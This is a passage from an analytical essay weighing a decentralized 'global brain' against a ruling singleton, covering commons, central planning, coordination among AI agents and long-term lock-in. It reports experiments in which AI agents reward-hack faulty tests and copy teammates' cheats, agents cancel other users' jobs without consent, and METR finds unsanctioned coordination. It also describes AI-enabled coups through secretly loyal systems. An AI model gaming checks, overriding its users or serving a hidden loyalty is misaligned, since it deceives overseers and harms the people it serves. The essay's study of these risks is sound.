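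The evolutionary theorist John Stewart uses the word "manager" for whatever stops free riders and supports those who help the group. A manager may be a ruler or a set of norms that people enforce on one another. Either way, it makes members bear the consequences of what they do to the group, as the penalty of 4 does on the pasture. A society with a commons may well need a manager in this sense, but not necessarily a ruler, so a global brain could in principle rely on norms.

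Norms still need people to enforce them, and those people lose something by doing so. Suppose a family that shuns a defector loses 2 in help at harvest time. If the shunning works, the defector starts to hold back, which is worth 1 to each of the other nine families. They gain 9 in total, but no single family gains enough to make up for the 2 it would lose by shunning, so each would rather another family did it. The families could hire a watchman for 10 a year. Each would pay 1 and keep 5, which is far better than nothing, but the watchman would then have power over them.

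Heylighen and the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson disagree about how far self-organization can reconcile conflicting goals. In *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (2021), a conversation between the two, Wilson calls the invisible hand "profoundly untrue". He argues that agents pursuing their own strategies form a well-functioning whole only if something has already selected them for their effect on the whole, as evolution has done with bees. Some primate societies, by contrast, are stable even though bullies run them.

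Heylighen replies that a large system is usually too complex for anyone to optimize. Each member can still adjust its behaviour until it no longer conflicts with its neighbours. If the neighbours do the same, order spreads from one member to the next. His best example of worldwide coordination is science, which has no separate Chinese, Russian and American versions. He concedes that the process works less well for global warming, and he accepts that some top-down policies are necessary or at least more efficient, provided that governments treat them as experiments. To get more people vaccinated against Covid, for instance, a government could try requiring vaccination in certain workplaces, giving vaccinated people privileges or making the vaccine easier to get, and see what works.

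Wilson has the stronger argument about commons. Science is a favourable example for local adjustment because discoveries, like encyclopaedia articles, are not used up. Local adjustment works when people who cause trouble face a response from their neighbours. Exhaust from one car warms the whole planet very slightly over many decades, so the driver gets no such response. A body that can make vaccination compulsory and later reverse the decision is a government, even if it treats its policies as provisional.

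### Villages that police themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people can often manage a commons without waiting for a government to do it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared communities that shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals, some of them for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who broke the rule and kept half the money, which gave him a good reason to enforce it.

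Fishers in Alanya, on the Turkish coast, hardly needed an official. They listed the good fishing spots, drew lots for them each September, and then moved along by one spot every day so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. Enforcement took almost no extra effort, because anyone who took a spot out of turn met the fisher whose turn it was, who had the most to lose.

Ostrom found that long-lasting arrangements tended to have clear boundaries, rules that the users could change, and penalties that started small and rose with repeated offences. Her findings are the best evidence that a community can handle the hard case by itself. They also fit Heylighen's claim that local people often know more than a distant planner.

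Her main cases were small, however, with 50 to 15,000 people who lived in one country and depended heavily on the resource. The pasture example shows why size matters. If a thousand families share the pasture, a family that holds back might still give up 4 and produce a benefit of 10, but that benefit is now split among all thousand. When they all hold back, each still ends up with 6. A lone defector gets 9.99, and each of the others loses only 0.01, which none of them will notice.

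Human psychology may be another obstacle. *The Naturalness of (Many) Social Institutions*, co-written by Michael Bang Petersen, suggests that systems for managing a commons seem obvious to people because such systems fit the way human minds evolved. If human minds evolved in small groups, people's intuitions may be a poor guide to managing an atmosphere that billions share.

Ostrom also found that larger systems often worked in layers, with local groups inside regional ones. A global brain could copy this design and leave most disputes to villages and cities. But at the top level, nearly two hundred states would still have conflicts over the atmosphere, and no official with authority over them monitors how much each one uses it.

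### Bad habits among AI agents

Software agents may end up doing much of a global brain's work, and Heylighen expects them to conflict less than people do. Animals evolved by competing for resources, whereas developers and users select AI for its usefulness. He therefore thinks AI has no drive to dominate, and that it absorbs ordinary human values from the text it learns from. Because its goals come from its users, conflict could still arise on the pasture, where an agent whose only goal was its own family's milk would recommend defecting. Heylighen also recognizes the problem of reward hacking, in which an AI exploits a flaw in how people measure success.

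Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents pick up reward hacking from one another. The 17 experiments involved six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. A typical cheat was code that recognized the faulty test and returned the wrong answer it required.

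In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected". This is a form of stigmergy, which Wikipedia also uses. The results below come from several experiments with one of OpenAI's models.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
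| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost certainly rejected | 34% |

Catching a cheat therefore did not stop it from influencing other agents. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them later cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission, and that the record also gives them a method that passes when honest code cannot. A third of agents cheated in the first round, before the record held any examples. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted.

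The largest experiment comes closest to a global brain. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no label showing whether anyone had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 percent of agents in the next round to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A single cheating neighbour could be enough for an agent to cheat, whereas a family in the conformity example needed to see a majority defect.

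Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating without any special authority. In networks where they posted warnings, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 percent, compared with 30 percent without warnings. But warnings were much less effective once the system had approved a cheat. In smaller teams, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 percent after the same warning about an accepted one. Whoever designs the check that accepts or rejects work therefore has considerable control over the norm, even if the agents are free to act as they choose. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests.

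On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so cheating might not spread at all in a network of such agents. The experiments show how easily a norm against cheating can collapse. But all the tasks were programming problems and the agents were not competing for a scarce resource, so the results do not show how agents would treat a commons.

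Agents sometimes coordinate where nobody wants them to, as the evaluation group METR found in August 2026 when it investigated unsanctioned coordination among OpenAI's agents.

### When nobody looks after the whole

A group can also fail without cheating, if each member does its own job and assumes that someone else is looking after the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided a project among eight coders. One project was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

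The program could not meet both goals. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it sent everyone else home at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

Teams caught fewer cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points with two less capable models. A second project, a news recommender, had to balance page views against misinformation. Teams did worse on safety there too, but Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Evidently, a model's behaviour on its own or in one kind of team doesn't reliably predict its behaviour in another kind of team.

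Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams tested the finished program less often, so they discovered fewer of its failures, and they were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. These differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the single agents' advantage on the sepsis project, but much less on the news recommender.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies that suit a system without a controller, but none worked reliably. They gave the team a group chat, had coders review one another's work, and told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down what a safe system required. On the sepsis project, teams with both measures caught a share of cases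 32 percentage points higher than ordinary teams did.

The ordinary teams had a manager and no direct contact between coders, so the study did not test self-organization in Heylighen's sense. The chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models. But the results count against the hope that a group will look after a shared goal once everyone feels responsible for it. The manager gave the safety lead authority to overrule the other coders on one matter, while they kept their own jobs. Countries that share an atmosphere have no manager to appoint a lead, so they would have to choose one themselves and obey it when its decisions went against them.

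## How a singleton handles conflicting goals

When people, companies or countries can't settle a dispute themselves, a singleton's top-level agency can always decide it and make everyone comply. That would help with many conflicts that a global brain might never resolve. But the decision can still be unfair or ill-informed, and the definition of a singleton leaves open whose goals it serves. The objections are strongest against a singleton that tries to run everything. One that enforces only a few rules avoids most of them, but it also leaves unresolved some of the conflicts that Bostrom wants a singleton to end.

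Most disputes would never reach the top-level agency. Neighbours who disagree about a fence rarely go to court, because each can guess what the court would decide and they settle for something close to it. In the shared pasture example, a guaranteed penalty of 4 made holding back the better choice for every family, so a family that believed in the penalty would never incur it. A top-level agency would have the same effect on countries, including the strongest ones, which no court can currently force to obey.

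### Bostrom's four coordination problems

Bostrom lists four problems that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve: arms races, a race to colonize space, extreme inequality and harmful evolution.

An arms race is costly for two countries even if they never go to war, but neither can safely disarm alone. A top-level agency makes it safe for both to disarm, because it can inspect their arsenals and stop either from attacking. But the agency has to keep enough force to defeat any rival, so both countries' safety then depends on whoever controls it.

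A race to colonize space could use up what Bostrom calls our "cosmic commons". Nobody owns distant stars yet, so whoever arrives first can take them. Suppose one group of settlers burns 90 percent of the resources at each star to reach the next one sooner, while another group burns 10 percent and travels more slowly. The wasteful group gets to most stars first, and most of the galaxy loses 90 percent of its resources. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson that predicts such a destructive race unless there is a singleton. A singleton could allocate territory before the ships left, so nobody would gain any by hurrying.

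Extreme inequality could arise if one state, group or person gained a decisive lead in a technology such as superintelligence and used it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. Bostrom suggests that a singleton formed beforehand might share the benefits more fairly, but he notes that the winner of a race to develop the technology might also form a singleton. His suggestion is therefore an argument for creating a good singleton before someone creates a bad one, and this argument could encourage such a race.

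The most elaborate argument is about evolution. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) expands his earlier worry that competition would eliminate hobbies. He imagines human minds copied into computers and divided into modules. A copied mind first rents a module to do its arithmetic, then one for language, and finally an "executive-module" to make its personal decisions. Each step makes it more productive, so minds that refuse fall behind. The result could be a rich and brilliant society with nobody conscious left to enjoy it. In a milder version, the workers stay conscious but do only drudgery.

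Because outsourcing is useful, Bostrom would tax it rather than ban it, and use the money to subsidise hobbyists, the minds that keep their worthwhile activities. Suppose there are equal numbers of outsourcers and hobbyists, and each outsourcer earns 12 a year while each hobbyist earns 10. A tax of 1 on every outsourcer pays for a subsidy of 1 to every hobbyist. Each then has 11, so competition no longer favours the outsourcers.

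Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market might not protect the hobbyists. More productive minds could rob them, openly or by influencing governments. The hobbyists or their descendants might lose interest in their hobbies. And the survival of hobbyists is a public good, so even if a million people want it, each can leave the others to pay for it.

A single country that protected them would fall behind, as Bostrom argued in 2002. Suppose subsidizing them cut the country's annual growth from 3 percent to 2 percent. A rival that started at the same size and paid no subsidies would be 2.7 times as large after a century and about 130 times as large after five centuries. Minds that can copy themselves within days might produce such a gap much sooner. A singleton could afford the subsidies because it has no rival to fall behind.

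This reasoning is sound if competition would reward mindless work, but Bostrom sees no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that. The policy also requires the agency to tell a conscious mind from an unconscious one that behaves similarly, which nobody yet knows how to do.

### Whose goals prevail

A singleton's inhabitants could choose its goals by voting, but majority votes can contradict one another, as the discursive dilemma shows. Even consistent votes can leave a minority with nothing.

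Suppose the world must decide what to do with a large forest and a large desert. The majority would gain 9 from getting its way on the forest and 2 from getting its way on the desert. The minority would gain 2 on the forest and 9 on the desert.

| Who decides | Majority gains | Minority gains |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes on each question | 11 | 0 |
| Each group decides the question it cares about more | 9 | 9 |
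| A founder who belongs to the minority | 0 | 11 |

The bargain produces the most in total, but a majority sure of winning both votes would lose 2 by accepting it. The two groups are more likely to agree before the singleton exists, while neither knows who will control it. If each has an even chance of winning control, fighting for it gives each an average of 5.5, minus the damage from the fight, while the bargain gives each 9.

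Whoever gains control must then keep the bargain. Bostrom speculates that advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance by letting others scan their thoughts and control their motives. In a war between coalitions, some hobbyists might trade their allegiance for a guarantee of protection and end up on the winning side. Governments today cannot bind themselves this way. A constitution comes closest, but people can amend or ignore it.

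Leaving everything to the founder is simpler, because one person's goals are easier to reconcile than everyone's. The founder might even choose to hold elections. But if the founder chooses badly, nobody can emigrate, and there is no better-run country that could step in or serve as a model. A company that built a ruling AI would be in the founder's position unless it handed the choice to others.

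Telling the AI to serve everyone would not resolve conflicts between people's goals. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers design most AI systems to satisfy one main user. They found that leading models often failed to keep stable priorities when several users' goals conflicted. The models also revealed more private information as conversations went on.

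### One agent for everyone, or one each

An agent that serves several people imperfectly may still do better than several agents that each serve one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios with up to five AI models. In one arrangement, a single coordinator acted for every user. In the others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents either could or could not message one another.

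In one scenario, four researchers shared an overnight computing budget of 100 million tokens, the units in which AI models process text, but their jobs needed 288 million. Nadia needed her results for an important review on Monday, while Rosa said hers could wait until Friday. All the jobs started automatically, so someone had to cancel or shrink some of them before the budget ran out. At first, each separate agent had information only about what its own user wanted.

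The results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings were as follows.

| Setting | Measure of success | One coordinator | Separate agents with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a queue before a software release | Value of completed fixes, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
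| Urgent patients at a fully booked clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip in which one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Much of the difference on the computing budget seems to arise because nobody takes responsibility for the whole. When teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent to 10 percent. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the results of the Claude teams at every size, even when the leader could only give advice. Leaders instructed to rank jobs strictly by value helped teams of four and eight beat the coordinator.

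A leader was not always necessary, though. In the software queue, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order of priority did about as well without a leader as with one. In the clinic, giving every agent better instructions, such as never to offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, well above the coordinator's rate.

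The clinic also provides some evidence for stigmergy. Agents there could read shared patient notes, and for most models, teams without direct messages did at least as well as teams with them. In the runs that allowed a comparison, Opus 5 did better without messages (81 percent) than with them (69.5 percent).

Authority alone was not always enough. When Paliskara and colleagues reran group orders that Opus 5 teams had got wrong, 45.5 percent came out right with no changes. Letting only one agent place the order raised this to just 47.4 percent, while blocking the order until the agent had read all its messages raised it to 73.1 percent. These results are more encouraging for a global brain than the comparison with the coordinator suggests, although the agents did not invent the rules themselves.

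With the shared budget, OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without it. A singleton that maximized total value could likewise sacrifice some people's goals without their consent.

The experiments support the claim that having someone responsible for the whole helps, at least when the requests allow a sensible compromise. They are much weaker evidence about the power to enforce decisions. In the computing-budget setting, every separate agent could cancel anyone's job, so greater power does not explain why the coordinator did better. Its instructions were to do its best for everyone, which settled in advance whose goals it should serve. Its users could not form an army or set up a rival coordinator.

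The coordinator also received every user's request in one place. A world government would have to find out what billions of people know and want, and some of them would have good reasons to mislead it.

### Whether one authority could know enough

Economists have argued for a century about whether a central planner could gather and use such knowledge. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) argued that a socialist state would lack the prices it needed to plan production. People could still trade consumer goods, and if they exchanged one cigar for five cigarettes, the planners would learn how they valued each. But the state would own all the land, factories and machines, so these would have no market prices because nobody would trade them. A planner therefore could not tell whether making shoes with more machinery or with more labour would cost society less.

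Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that much useful knowledge is local and short-lived, like a shipper's knowledge that a steamer is about to leave half empty. Statistics lose such details because they lump together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek therefore wanted the "man on the spot" to make the decision, using prices to learn what he needs to know about everywhere else. If tin becomes scarce, its users only have to notice that it costs more, without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

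The Soviet economy is the main historical evidence. It suffered from the lack of feedback that Turchin criticized, and also from the number of decisions the state had to make. In a 1990 foreword to Mises's essay, the former Soviet economist Yuri Maltsev wrote that the state set 22 million prices and over 90 million work quotas. Official statistics showed that 234 of 277 basic consumer goods were missing from the state's distribution system. Maltsev was a fierce opponent of socialism, but these figures are consistent with the sort of failure that Hayek expected.

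The Polish economist Oskar Lange thought planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything in surplus. A planning board would use the same feedback loop as the sellers in the bread market. In 1967, Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age", as Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) recounts. In 1962, the Soviet cyberneticist Victor Glushkov had already proposed a national computer network for planning, but the authorities balked at the cost.

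AI has revived Lange's hope. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens Hayek's case by turning know-how that used to stay in people's heads into data that a headquarters can copy, and by letting the headquarters process far more of that data at once.

Their model compares a headquarters that owns all the local businesses with managers who each own one. If the managers are alike and their know-how can be transferred, central ownership certainly produces more when

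*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Here *N* is the number of businesses and *K* is the number headquarters can keep track of. *λ* is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and *α* is the share of the ordinary return that a manager could earn alone.

Suppose there are 21 cafés and *α* is 0.5. If the headquarters can follow only three cafés, coordination has to multiply returns by more than 10.85 to meet the condition. If AI lets the headquarters follow all 21, coordination only has to multiply returns by more than 1.55.

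Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to firms that have already centralized, such as Mrs. Fields Cookies. In the 1980s, its headquarters used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons to keep some decisions local. AI has little data about rare situations, for example, and a distant controller would react too slowly in some emergencies. They expect these reasons to weaken as AI improves.

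This is good evidence that a large company can centralize more of its decisions. It does not resolve Mises's objection, because Mrs. Fields bought its flour and ovens at prices set in an outside market. A singleton that owned everything would have no outside prices to rely on.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that some knowledge does not exist until competition creates it. Sony's market research found no demand for a portable tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. Its success revealed a demand that no survey could have measured, partly because people did not want a Walkman until they had seen one. The economics blogger DBx (2026) quotes a related statement from the AI company Thinking Machines, which blamed the failure of central planning on the nature of productive knowledge,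 much of which is local and fleeting, and not on "insufficient intelligence".

The Walkman is a mixed example, because Morita, as the boss, overruled the rest of the company. A planner could also take chances on odd products, but in a market, another company could have tried if Sony had refused. An AI planner would need to let people test ideas it expected to fail and give them enough resources to do so.

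*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) provides little evidence that planning works better than markets, though its simulation is a useful design for a fairer test. It compared a planner with two kinds of market in an artificial economy of 150 sectors. On a combined score for shortages, inequality, pollution and other harms, where lower is better, the planner averaged 0.10 and the better market 0.27. But Fernández Salguero lists several design choices that helped the planner. The planner had information about which industries supplied which others, but the market's firms did not use it. In a typical run, about 41 percent of sectors had no firm assigned to them. The program also set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero in advance.

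A superintelligence might overcome limits that defeated human planners. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026), which restates the ideas of Mises and Hayek in formal logic, covers only "flesh-and-blood policy agents" and excludes any all-knowing planner. Yet such a planner might still prefer to use prices. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) asks whether a fully automated economy would need central planning, and revisits the work of the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich. Kantorovich developed linear programming as a method for planning production, but economists also generally credit him with showing that a market of competing agents produces most efficiently.

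An example shows how planning and prices are connected. A planner has 100 kilograms of tin. A can factory can use up to 60 kilograms and creates 5 units of value from each. A solder plant can use up to 80 and creates 3 units from each, and a toymaker creates only 2. The best plan gives 60 kilograms to the can factory and 40 to the solder plant. One more kilogram would go to the solder plant and be worth 3, so the planner can set the price of tin at 3 and let the firms choose. The can factory buys all it can use, the toymaker buys none, and the solder plant breaks even and takes the rest. If the supply falls to 50 kilograms, an extra kilogram is worth 5 to the can factory, so the price rises to 5 and the solder plant stops buying.

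Hayek made the same observation in 1945, that even a single controlling mind would have to use numerical indices like prices. A sensible singleton might therefore leave most of the economy to markets and only enforce contracts and limit pollution. *The global brain and the emerging economy of abundance* (Goertzel, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2017) contrasts an economy run by an AI "Nanny" with one based on voluntary exchange and shared resources.

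The knowledge problem is a strong objection to a singleton that plans everything and a much weaker one to a singleton that sets a few rules. But even a few rules require knowledge. To prevent an arms race, the agency must find weapons that people are trying to hide, and prices will not reveal them.

### Ruling through others

A ruler has to act through others, however much it knows. A dictator needs officers and tax collectors, who may have ambitions of their own. A ruling AI could use copies of itself, which would start out with the same goals. The copies might not keep those goals, because experience and upgrades can change a mind in unexpected ways. Bostrom suggests a safety pact, in which a mind copies itself before an upgrade and authorizes the copy to reverse any changes it disapproves of.

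For distant colonies, he proposes that a singleton send out only settlers with a built-in desire to obey its basic laws. One law would require them to give their descendants the same desire. Another would require stricter checks as technology improved, so that the risk of disobedience in each generation approached zero.

The risk of disloyalty would have to fall quickly from one generation to the next. If it stays at 1 percent, the chance that a hundred generations in a row stay loyal is only 37 percent. If it starts at 1 percent and halves each generation, the chance that the line stays loyal forever is about 98 percent. If it falls slowly, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 101, then 1 in 102, it still approaches zero, but the chance of unbroken loyalty drops to a half after 99 generations and eventually to almost nothing. Bostrom adds that a singleton could postpone settling space until it had the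 technology to control its colonies.

Loyal copies may also coordinate badly, because they tend to make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents saw the same record and chose how to fill up to eight jobs. Groups using a model called Sol completed 6 jobs on average, 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, and 5.12 when all nine received the same number. The different numbers gave the agents a way to make different choices. They also helped Google's Gemini, but not Anthropic's Haiku, whose agents all kept choosing the same option.

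*CooperBench* (2026) reports that coding agents working together did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. A singleton with many delegates would therefore face some of a global brain's problems. Its advantage is that it could assign jobs, appoint a safety lead or replace a delegate that disobeyed. But if it used copies to check other copies, they might all miss the same fault.

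### Conflicts that remain after a ruling

A ruling settles what people are allowed to do, but they may still want something else. Suppose the top-level agency lets the group that wants growth dam the valley where the group that wants stability lives. The residents move because they can't win, but many still want their valley back. The agency may have to guard the dam for decades. If people become afraid to complain, the agency will also know even less about which of its decisions are causing harm.

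Bostrom replies that a good singleton could deliberately maintain a variety of societies and enforce only background conditions. The two groups could then live in different regions under different laws. They would no longer have to agree on one way of life, and neither could conquer the other.

This works best for conflicts that distance can resolve. It would not help if both groups had good reasons to want the same valley, or if one region's factories warmed the other. The agency would then have to either impose another rule or let the two groups settle the matter themselves, which would bring all the difficulties that a global brain would have.

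Bostrom's four problems also require different amounts of control. To prevent arms races, a singleton mainly has to find and stop dangerous weapons, but to prevent a wasteful race into space, it must also allocate territory. To prevent extreme inequality, it may have to control important technologies or redistribute what they produce. To steer evolution, it would have to tax some kinds of minds, subsidize others and perhaps forbid the most dangerous ones. A singleton that did all this could still permit many ways of life, but people would notice it much more than one that only prevented wars.

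## Whether either arrangement would last

The good or harm either arrangement could do depends heavily on how long it lasts. A global brain could change in more ways, because it could split into rival networks or one member could take it over. A singleton that survives its early years is more likely to last, which makes a bad one especially dangerous. But a global brain that no longer needed people could be almost as hard to escape.

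An arrangement can last even if its goals change. A world republic might last ten thousand years while rewriting its laws every decade, and a ruling AI might keep its original goals for just as long. Neither world would return to having several independent powers, but only the AI would fix what people could do with the future.

An arrangement can last a long time without being permanent. Under the test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it.

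### Splitting into rival blocs

Heylighen considers whether groups of countries might form separate superorganisms, each with its own rules and few exchanges with the others. He thinks this unlikely because of how the Cold War ended. The capitalist and communist blocs seemed roughly matched, but technological progress speeds up further progress, so a small difference in speed became a large gap. Eventually everyone could see which bloc was doing better, and the slower one came under growing pressure to open up and adopt what worked.

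The arithmetic is correct but limited. If two blocs start out equal and grow by 4 percent and 2 percent a year, the faster-growing one will be 2.4 times the size of the other after 45 years, about the length of the Cold War.

But the slower bloc can also copy the leader. Suppose it falls behind by another 2 percent each year, while copying closes a tenth of the gap each year. The gap then stops growing at about 20 percent, because a tenth of 20 is 2. Heylighen could reply that copying is a way of opening up, but the opening can be very limited. China has bought and copied foreign technology for decades while blocking many foreign websites.

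The Cold War is also a single case, and Heylighen's account of it weakens the general rule. He blames the Soviet economy's lack of feedback, which explains why a badly organized bloc fell behind but gives no reason to expect a large gap between two blocs with working markets.

Falling behind also does not force a government to open up. Rulers who would lose power by opening up may prefer to keep their country poor, as North Korea's have. A declining bloc might even start a war while it still had a chance of winning. Heylighen thinks that probably only a major catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, could stop global integration, but a nuclear war is most likely between rival blocs.

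A multipolar world could also be an end state, because a lagging bloc can survive indefinitely if others can't conquer it. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* considers a future in which people divide up the stars and a star system is much easier to defend than to attack. Whoever received a system at the start could then keep it forever. Some systems might change hands through trade or gifts, but the final division would still depend heavily on the first one. On Earth, nuclear weapons may already protect weaker countries in a similar way.

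If Heylighen is right, a large bloc is unlikely to stay completely isolated, but two or three blocs could still trade with one another while keeping separate networks and rules.

### Converging on one standard

Another of Heylighen's arguments against a lasting split relies on increasing returns. When people choose between options of similar value, they tend to pick the one they encounter most often, which makes it more common still. Heylighen cites the economist Brian Arthur's work on how this process can end in lock-in, when one option has driven out the rest. VHS video cassettes, for example, eventually displaced Betamax.

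Suppose that in each round everyone chooses again between options A and B, and that a person picks A with probability

*s*²/(*s*² + (1 − *s*)²),

where *s* is A's current share. The squares exaggerate any lead. If A starts with 60 percent, the probability is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69, and in a large population this becomes A's new share. If B is twice as good as A, its term (1 − *s*)² counts double.

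| A's share at the start | Quality of B | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | Same as A | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| 60% | Twice as good | 53% | 39% | 17% |
| 70% | Twice as good | 73% | 79% | 87% |

When the options are equally good, a very small lead is enough to win. A lead of 51 to 49 grows to over 99 percent in seven rounds. In the last row, B loses despite being twice as good because it starts too far behind. It needs more than a third of the users to win.

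Whether the world ends up with one standard or several depends on how much of it people can see. Suppose standards A and B compete in a world with two equal halves, and A has 90 percent of one half and 30 percent of the other. If people see only their own half, A takes over the first and B the second. If everyone sees the whole world, A has 60 percent and wins everywhere. Heylighen expects fast global communication to have this effect, but blocs that filtered their networks would block it, so the argument works only if the blocs are already fairly open.

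A single standard need not harm a global brain. TCP/IP, for example, carries every kind of opinion. But if everyone relied on the same AI model for answers, the network would lose the variety that Heylighen thinks makes it intelligent.

Lock-in is also hard to reverse without someone to organize the change, and a global brain would have no one to do that. Sweden could switch from driving on the left to driving on the right on a single Sunday in 1967 because its government could order everyone to switch at once.

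Convergence could also turn a global brain into a singleton. If people everywhere adopted one detailed code and enforced it on one another, they would form the self-enforcing kind of singleton that Bostrom describes, with nobody in charge. If someone owned the code, though, that owner might end up in charge.

### How one member could take over

Heylighen expects integration to make a takeover harder, because it is harder for one organization to dominate others when they all depend on one another. He suggests that this prospect may explain why the United States, which has the most power to lose, distrusts the United Nations.

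This works only if the dependence is mutual. Heylighen himself expects some global monopolies, such as in computer operating systems. A thousand firms may depend on one software company that would lose little if any one of them left. But a monopoly is far from a singleton, since a government can break up the company or arrest its managers. To become a singleton, the company's owner would also have to overcome the world's police forces and armies.

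Until now, seizing power has required the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse. If a coup needs 20 officers and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 go along is about 12 percent. If one AI system does all 20 jobs, there may be only one decision, so the same 10 percent chance of refusal leaves the coup with a 90 percent chance of going ahead. If the plotters trained the system to obey them, it might not refuse at all.

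Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identified three main risks behind this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to the leader personally. Someone could hide a secret loyalty in systems that other people later trust with weapons. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy or hacking, which could give them something like a decisive strategic advantage.

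Convergence would make such a takeover easier. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), humanity has been resilient because its many parts tend to fail in different ways. If the world's armies and power grids ran on copies of one model, a single hidden loyalty could affect them all.

A coup in one country would not by itself create a singleton, because other nuclear powers could still resist. The plotters would need either a country that already dominated the rest or control of systems that other countries' armies also relied on. They could gain that control if a global brain had converged on one company's AI.

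### What could make a singleton permanent

Bostrom thinks that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable" because surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might let it stop every internal challenge. He is claiming that this is possible, and it depends on how those technologies develop.

The history of failed regimes gives some support to the idea that a singleton would last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, list foreign intervention, ageing and death, and technological or social changes that favour new values among the past sources of instability. A singleton would have no foreign rivals, and one run by a machine would not age. It could also forbid technologies that threatened its values, although it would have to recognize them in time.

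To last, such a regime would have to preserve its goals, carry them out and prevent anyone from disrupting it. Preserving them is probably the easiest part, because computers can compare copies and correct errors. If each stored copy has a 1 percent chance of going wrong in a year, and a yearly repair follows the majority of three copies, an error can survive only if at least two go wrong in the same year. The chance of that is about 0.03 percent. With five copies, the chance that a majority goes wrong falls to about 0.001 percent. But these figures hold only if the copies fail independently, and a virus could corrupt them all.

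Carrying out the goals is harder. A law to protect every citizen, written before anyone could copy a mind, does not settle whether a copy is a citizen. The law's meaning could drift even if its text stayed the same. An AI's values might also shift with experience. Older copies could check newer ones, as in Bostrom's safety pact, but they might not understand the situations the newer ones faced.

A singleton run by people would also have to manage succession. When a dictator dies, rival heirs may divide the army, leaving the world with two powers at the top. A republic can replace its leaders peacefully through elections if the losers accept the result, but its voters might also decide to dissolve it. A ruling machine is therefore more likely to be permanent than any human government.

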